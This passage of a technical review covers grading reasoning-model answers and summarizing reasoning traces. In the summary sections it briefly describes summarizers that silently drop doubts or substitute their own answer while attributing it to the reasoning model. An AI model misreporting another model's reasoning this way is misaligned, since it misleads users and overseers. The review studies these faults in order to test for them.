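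The two-point loss for gpt-oss-120b is the best estimate of this safeguard's effect, and it is within the test's margin of error. The loss is probably larger on other kinds of question, because every AIME answer is a whole number. For example, if an output says "Jupiter" and the answer key says "B", an extractor that can't see the question can't supply the letter. Matching the copied text to the options afterwards helps only if the output uses the same wording as the options. If a question asks for a + b and the output stops at "a = 3 and b = 4", a strict extractor should return nothing, even though the answer is clearly 7.

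Withholding the question doesn't hide it completely either, because traces tend to restate it. The trace about number bases, for example, opens with the whole problem. This may partly explain why removing the question did so little harm. Giving the extractor only the response, or only its last few sentences, would hide more.

### Judges that lean one way

A judge can be wrong in two directions, and some judges are wrong mostly in one. Jo and colleagues tested several on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions whose key lists many accepted forms of each answer. All but xVerify, another model trained as a judge, used the same long grading prompt. For comparison, the first row shows regeneration followed by simple text matching:

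| Method or judge | Qwen3-32B's answers accepted | R1-Llama-8B's answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration and text matching | 55.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| xVerify-8B | 0.0% | 47.7% |

People then checked 100 judgements from each of several methods. Qwen3-32B had rejected 43 of 51 right answers, and R1-Llama-8B had accepted 64 of 70 wrong ones. Text matching after regeneration had accepted no wrong answers but missed ten right ones.

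Some of what Jo and colleagues call model bias may come from a fault in their set-up. Qwen3-14B gave plausible results with the same prompt on which Qwen3-32B rejected nearly everything, so the larger model may have written its verdicts in a form the program wasn't written to handle. xVerify's score of exactly zero for four of the five models also looks more like a malfunction than a real assessment of their answers. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that xVerify failed completely to follow instructions when given a prompt other than its own. If Jo and colleagues used an unsuitable prompt, that would explain the zeros.

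More reliable judges also tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automatic checkers, cites a test on MATH-500 in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites an exception, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in another test but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

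Such errors do more than shift every score up or down. If a is a model's true accuracy, p the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and n the share of right answers it rejects, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)p.

With the MATH-500 rates, a model that is right 90% of the time would score about 79%, and one that is right 50% of the time would score about 59%. The judge would halve the gap between them by underrating the stronger model and overrating the weaker one.

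Even strong judge models can be too lenient. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 giving credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct. In the same comparison, a strict rule rejected a correct answer because each of its four solutions was in a separate box.

### Trained extractors and verifiers

A model trained for the job can be small and still read well. Yu and colleagues trained 19 extractors, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,900 outputs. GPT-4 labelled each output twice, and people relabelled the mathematics questions and any output on which the two labels differed. On kinds of task that the extractors hadn't seen in training, the results were:

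| Method | Right answer extracted | Right verdict on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from OpenCompass, a testing program | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The verdicts are right more often than the extractions because when a program misreads a wrong answer, it usually still marks it wrong. Researchers who check only the verdicts will therefore underestimate how often their program misreads an output. The OpenCompass rules covered only option letters and mathematics. Extracting answers from 800 outputs cost about $5 with GPT-4 and two cents with the smaller xFinder.

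Most of those outputs predate reasoning models. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to handle the longer outputs of reasoning models. The judge reads the full output, and its training data includes over a thousand ways of phrasing a final answer. The unfamiliar tests included outputs from QwQ-32B, a model absent from the training data. On these tests, even the version with 0.5 billion parameters agreed with human labels 95.5% of the time, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o and 78.2% for the best set of rules.

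Chen, Yu and colleagues also let GPT-4o reason before each verdict. On their main test set, this raised its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% and its cost from $13.09 to $20.15. Accuracy fell slightly on the unfamiliar tests. Longer reasoning seems to help very little with checking an answer against a key.

CompassVerifier adds a label for invalid outputs, such as those that stop partway, repeat themselves or decline to answer. To build a hard test, Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million outputs and dropped those on which three ordinary models agreed. They then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest with several prompts, which let them drop more, and people labelled the cases still in dispute. On this test, which treats invalid outputs as incorrect, CompassVerifier's largest version scored 90.8%, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 80.8% for xVerify-8B. When judges had to label invalid outputs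 separately, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 recognized them much less reliably than correct or incorrect ones. They often missed repetition and cut-off text, a serious weakness when judging long reasoning.

Each of these models does best in its own developers' paper. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, provide a later comparison on four tests:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.4% |
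| Math-Verify, a set of rules for mathematics | 65.8% |
| xVerify-8B | 84.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the tests' own prompts | 91.0% |
| AutoVerifier | 93.1% |

A cheap general model with an ordinary prompt now does slightly better than the specialist judges of 2025, so training a judge has become harder to justify. A small specialist with tools is still competitive. CoSineVerifier, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run calculations and convert units, averaged 92.7% on three of the tests, compared with 93.0% for AutoVerifier.

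Some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the tests. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases in which AutoVerifier still disagreed with the answer key, and attributed 53 to ambiguous questions or doubtful labels and 27 to AutoVerifier.

### Calling a model only when a rule fails

Most outputs state their answer plainly enough for a rule to extract it, so many systems try a rule first. They differ in when they pass an output to the model.

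Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, call a judge only if a rule finds neither a box nor the word "Answer:" in the output. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the last 20 tokens of the output, and decides whether those tokens contain the reference answer or an equivalent. This takes little compute and keeps the judge from picking an answer out of the middle of a trace. But 20 tokens is very few. In the train example, they would include "135 minutes, not 95", and a judge that took its instructions literally would find the reference answer there and accept the output.

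*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a system that calls the model only when the rule marks an answer as wrong. This increased the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were correct. Using the model alone could be worse, partly because small models overthought some simple cases. The system's weakness is that it doesn't recheck answers the rule accepts, so every error it corrects raises the score.

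How much a model improves on a rule depends on the type of answer. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a trained verifier accepted 78.7%. The rule did worst on lists and free text. But the sample contained only answers that Gemini had judged correct, so it can't show how many wrong answers the verifier would accept.

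AutoVerifier's rules can return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and only abstentions go to the model. Zhao and colleagues built the rules from a model judge's recurring mistakes on 5,000 examples. Another model proposed each rule, and the researchers kept it only if it caused no new errors when they reran all the examples. One rule accepts "6.79" for "6.79 Nm" if the question specifies newton metres, and abstains if the output ends with several different numbers.

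On the four tests, these rules settled 32% of cases without a model call, and their answers always agreed with the answer key. They prevented 149 mistakes that the model would have made alone. Letting a rule abstain seems the safest of these designs, because the program doesn't have to treat every match as an answer or every failure to match as a mistake.

### Choosing a method

This procedure combines the safer parts of these systems:

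1. Decide whether the aim is to report what the model answered or to get the best answer available. For the second aim, use regeneration, and describe the result as a new answer.
2. Separate the response from the trace, and record whether the output ended normally.
3. Apply a strict rule to the response. Accept its result only if it finds exactly one final answer in a permitted form.
4. If the rule fails, give the response to an extractor without the question. Ask for an exact copy of the words that state the final answer, and check that they occur in the response.
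5. Compare the answer with the key in code. If code can't compare them, as with some formulas and free text, use a judge. Show it the question, the key and the extracted answer, but not the rest of the output, where it might find the right answer by accident.
6. Return "no answer" if the output stops before it states one, if it leaves two candidates standing, if it declines to answer, or if the extractor's words don't occur in the response. Use an explicit label, as Laddha and colleagues do with "UNABLE_TO_EXTRACT", and report how often it occurs.
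7. Read a sample of accepted and rejected outputs from each model. A judge that is fair to one model's style may reject another's, and an overall error rate would hide this.

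## Summarising the reasoning with a second model

A second-model summary is a short account of one model's reasoning trace, written by another model. An extracted answer is only a number, a letter or a few words, but a summary also covers the grounds for the answer, the options the reasoning model rejected, and any remaining uncertainty. It can therefore give the right answer and still mislead the reader about how the reasoning model reached it or how much uncertainty remained.

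### One trace and three summaries

In this invented example, someone borrows a library book on 3 March for 14 days and asks when it is due. The trace reads, "Adding 14 days to 3 March gives 17 March. But if 3 March counts as the first day, the fourteenth day is 16 March. I think most libraries don't count the first day, but I can't check what this one does. I'll go with 17 March."

Three summaries of it might read:

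- Faithful: "The model added 14 days and chose 17 March. It also considered 16 March, which is right if the first day counts, and it couldn't check the library's rule."
- Doubt dropped: "The model added 14 days to 3 March and got 17 March."
- Answer replaced: "The model counted 3 March as the first day and got 16 March."

| Summary | Answer a reader would take from it | Doubt kept? | Claims missing from the trace |
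|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 17 March | yes | none |
| Doubt dropped | 17 March | no | none |
| Answer replaced | 16 March | no | that the model chose 16 March |

Everything in the second summary is true, and it would pass any check of the final answer alone, but a borrower who read it would have no reason to ask the library. The third summary settles the question with the summarizer's own answer and attributes that answer to the reasoning model, so it misrepresents the trace even if 16 March is the right date.

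### What the vendors show

Most readers of second-model summaries see them in commercial products, where the vendor hides the trace and offers a summary instead. Anthropic says in its *Thinking* guide that a different model writes the summary and that the reasoning model never receives it. OpenAI mentions "summarizers" that vary from model to model, but doesn't identify them. Google describes its summaries as condensed versions of the model's "raw thoughts", but doesn't say what writes them.

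Anthropic tells customers that its summaries preserve the key ideas. None of the three guides explains whether a summary keeps rejected answers or unresolved doubts. There is little independent evidence, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning, and that one vendor summary covered only closing remarks about formatting.

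OpenAI's example shows how easily a reader could mistake a summary for the reasoning itself. When a user asks for the capital of France, the response is six words long. The summary is more than 70 words long, is written in the first person, and discusses such matters as whether to mention the charm of Paris.

Google and Anthropic can also send a summary in pieces while the model is still reasoning, so an early piece may contain an answer that the model later rejects. In the train example, a user might read that the journey takes 95 minutes before the model changes its answer to 135.

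A response may have no summary even when the model reasoned. Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, leave it out unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also makes customers opt in. A reply in its developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirms that o3 and o3-pro sometimes returned no summary even then, particularly when the request included tools. Google's Japanese guide *Gemini の思考* warns that some kinds of thought, such as images, may have no text summary.

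### Replacing each attempt with its outcome

Other systems condense the reasoning while it is still under way, so the reader of the condensed text is the reasoning model itself. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, trained models to work like this:

1. A program splits existing traces at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Each piece becomes a "try".
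2. A second model, Llama-70B-Instruct, reads the question, a little of the earlier text and the try. It writes the main conclusion in a sentence or two, as an "outcome".
3. The researchers train a smaller model on a million traces in this form, so that it learns to write both tries and outcomes.
4. They train it again with each try hidden once its outcome is complete, so that it learns to rely on the outcomes.
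5. When the model is in use, a program deletes each try as soon as the model has written the outcome.

The second model writes outcomes only for the training data. In use, the reasoning model summarizes its own work.

In the training data, a try averaged 689 tokens and an outcome 103, so deleting the tries saves memory by leaving the model about 15% as much text to reread. It doesn't save output tokens, because the model still has to write every try, and the outcomes add about 15% to what it writes.

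These are some of the results for Llama-Nemotron-8B:

| Questions | Trained on ordinary traces | Trained on tries and outcomes | Same model, tries deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| GSM8K | 90.4% | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Average of seven tests | 71.0% | 73.6% | 67.2% |

Writing outcomes raised the average by 2.6 points, while deleting the tries lowered it by 6.4 points, below the model's score after ordinary training. On AIME, the model's correct answers fell from 19 out of 30 to 14.

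Even the gain from writing outcomes may come only partly from the summaries. When Sarwar and colleagues replaced every word of the outcomes in the training data with a blank symbol, the average was still 72.2%. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average rose by 5.1 points, but about 90% of that gain came from two tests with only 30 and 40 questions.

Sarwar and colleagues give two reasons for the loss from deletion. The program may cut a step in half, leaving an incomplete outcome. Llama may also have misread the conclusion of an attempt when it wrote the training examples. Neither fault matters much while the model can still reread the working, but after deletion it can't recover the true conclusion.

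*LightThinker++* (2026) describes this kind of loss in a different system that condenses reasoning. On a grade-school problem, the model needed to carry forward 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000, but kept only the last two. It had already reached the right answer in its reasoning, but its final answer was wrong. Such failures were common on GSM8K. They have the same effect as harmful overthinking, but condensing causes the error.

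### Deleting spent steps

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Free()*, took a more cautious approach. Their system, Free()LM, writes no summary. It deletes passages that the model no longer needs and keeps the rest word for word:

1. The model reasons for 5,000 tokens and pauses.
2. The system switches on a small trained add-on, which reads the trace and marks each useless passage by its opening and closing words.
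3. A program deletes those passages.
4. The system switches the add-on off, and the model continues from the shortened trace. The cycle can repeat up to 50 times.

To train the add-on, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose about 8,000 passages to delete. They then had a model continue eight times with each passage and eight times without it, and kept a deletion only if it didn't lower accuracy. This left 6,648 examples.

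These are averages over six sets of difficult questions:

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with deletions | Tokens, normal | Tokens, with deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 48.1% | 17,500 | 13,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.5% | 62.3% | 18,100 | 15,900 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.2% | 70.5% | 26,100 | 19,300 |

Deletion improved accuracy here but lowered it in Structured Thoughts. The studies used different models and tests, but one likely reason is that Free()LM deletes only what the add-on selects, while Structured Thoughts deletes every try. Zheng and colleagues also checked that their training deletions did no harm, but Sarwar and colleagues describe no such check on the outcomes.

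Some of the gain probably came from preventing endless repetition. Of 480 ordinary traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME questions, 31 reached the length limit, and 26 of those were repeating themselves.

The token counts may leave out text that the model wrote and the program then deleted, so the model may not have written less. On one set of questions, Qwen3-235B took 552 seconds per question with the system and 353 without it, although the memory needed for the text fell by 45%. Zheng and colleagues also report that the system raised accuracy from zero on a small number of questions where this model had written more than 80,000 tokens, but they give the new accuracy as about 50% in their abstract and 28% in their conclusion.

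Choosing what to delete seems to need training. With only a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised Qwen3-8B's average by 1.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the trained add-on. In one case, Gemini deleted a coordinate set-up that the reasoning model then had to write again. But a trained add-on can work on another model's traces. The one built for Qwen3-8B raised the accuracy of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale from 83.5% to 85.9% on a set of olympiad problems and cut its tokens by 46%.

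### How to test a summary

A good test should catch both bad summaries in the library example, which takes at least three checks: whether a reader reaches the trace's final answer from the summary alone, whether the summary keeps the model's doubts, and whether it adds claims that aren't in the trace. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of text because few studies from 2025 or 2026 apply any of these checks to summaries of reasoning traces.

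The closest study to the first check is *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which rewrote traces at four levels, from light editing to heavy restructuring, and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to check whether each version reached the same final answer as the original. On one set of problems, 94% of the lightest rewrites and 86% of the heaviest were judged to match. On the other set, the rates ranged from 91% to 99%.

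Rates like these can hide cases where the summarizer replaced the trace's answer with its own. Suppose a summarizer ignores the trace and solves the problem itself. If it and the reasoning model are each right 90% of the time, independently, their answers will match on at least 81% of questions. Traces that end in a wrong answer make a better test, because a summarizer that solves the problem itself will often give a different answer. Hiding the question from the summarizer is also safer, as it is with an extractor.

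*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a stricter version that tests whether the summary preserves the reasoning as well as the answer. The researchers replaced the final answer in a solution with question marks, had a model condense the solution, and checked whether a reader could still work out the answer. They warn that a clue such as "the answer is a two-digit prime" could give away the answer without the reasoning. A person may also find the short version hard to follow even if a model can recover the answer from it.

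The best evidence for the second check comes from medicine. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 marked expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia". Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) summarized the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite ones. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this.

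Some of the apparent losses may be labelling errors, because reviewers found that only 82% of a sample of the marked expressions were correct. But random labelling errors wouldn't explain why the models so often made statements more certain.

Summarising might remove even more of the doubt from reasoning traces, because much of it is in casual phrases such as "hmm" and "I think". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt, which made the formal ones relatively more prominent. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens to reasoning traces.

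The third check has to list the summary's claims and look for each one in the trace. Several studies start from the original text instead, which finds omissions but not additions. *KEEP-Bench* (2026) counts a condensed text as faithful only if it preserves every piece of evidence needed, including the conditions under which a statement holds. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) applies a similar check to summaries that replace the earlier part of a coding agent's conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary preserved, dropped or contradicted each of the user's constraints, and had to quote the summary as evidence. It found only three contradictions among 269 constraints.

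Summaries may contradict the text more often when the summarizer disagrees with it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that silently override what they are summarizing. In one of its categories, the summarizer's reasoning follows the text but its summary doesn't, so reading that reasoning wouldn't always reveal the problem.

### What readers notice

A reader who has only the summary can't see what it leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar problem when people read flawed reasoning. When a step was missing, people overlooked the flaw and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of trials, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented content. Leaving out a doubt that was in the original reasoning is also an omission, so it may be the fault readers are least likely to catch.

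Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested summaries of reasoning directly. They showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics questions that most of them couldn't solve, and asked whether each answer was right. Half were. There were five groups of 25 people, and GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries. The last column here is calculated from their accuracy figures:

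| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The summary hardly changed people's judgements. People were best at spotting wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, which suggests that a summary would be more useful if it included the case against its conclusion. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

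### Why a faithful summary keeps the mistake

A faithful summary of the original train example has to give 135 as the final answer, because the trace ends with 135. That summary would pass all three checks but give the user the wrong journey time. A summary that gave 95 would be more helpful here, but only because the summarizer had solved the problem itself. A summarizer that does this might replace a right answer with a wrong one on another question.

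A faithful summary can still help the reader find the error if it includes the rejected answer. "Counting gave 95 and subtracting gave 135, and the model answered 135" gives the reader a good reason to check, which is missing from "The model subtracted the times and got 135".

The risk is greater when the condensed text replaces the trace during the reasoning. In Structured Thoughts, the outcome of the last try might be just "The journey takes 135 minutes". Once the program deletes the working, the model can no longer find the faulty subtraction. Free()LM might delete the wrong part, because the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used to collect deletions treats corrected errors and superseded reasoning as waste. In the train example, the model drops 95 for 135, so the correct calculation would count as superseded.

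Models also recover poorly from an error that stays in their text. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) made models continue from the first 15% of a response that had ended in a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. Running several attempts in parallel and having them exchange summaries of up to 256 tokens reduced the loss for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 19.9 points to 7.8. Each summary came from another attempt, which hadn't necessarily made the same mistake.
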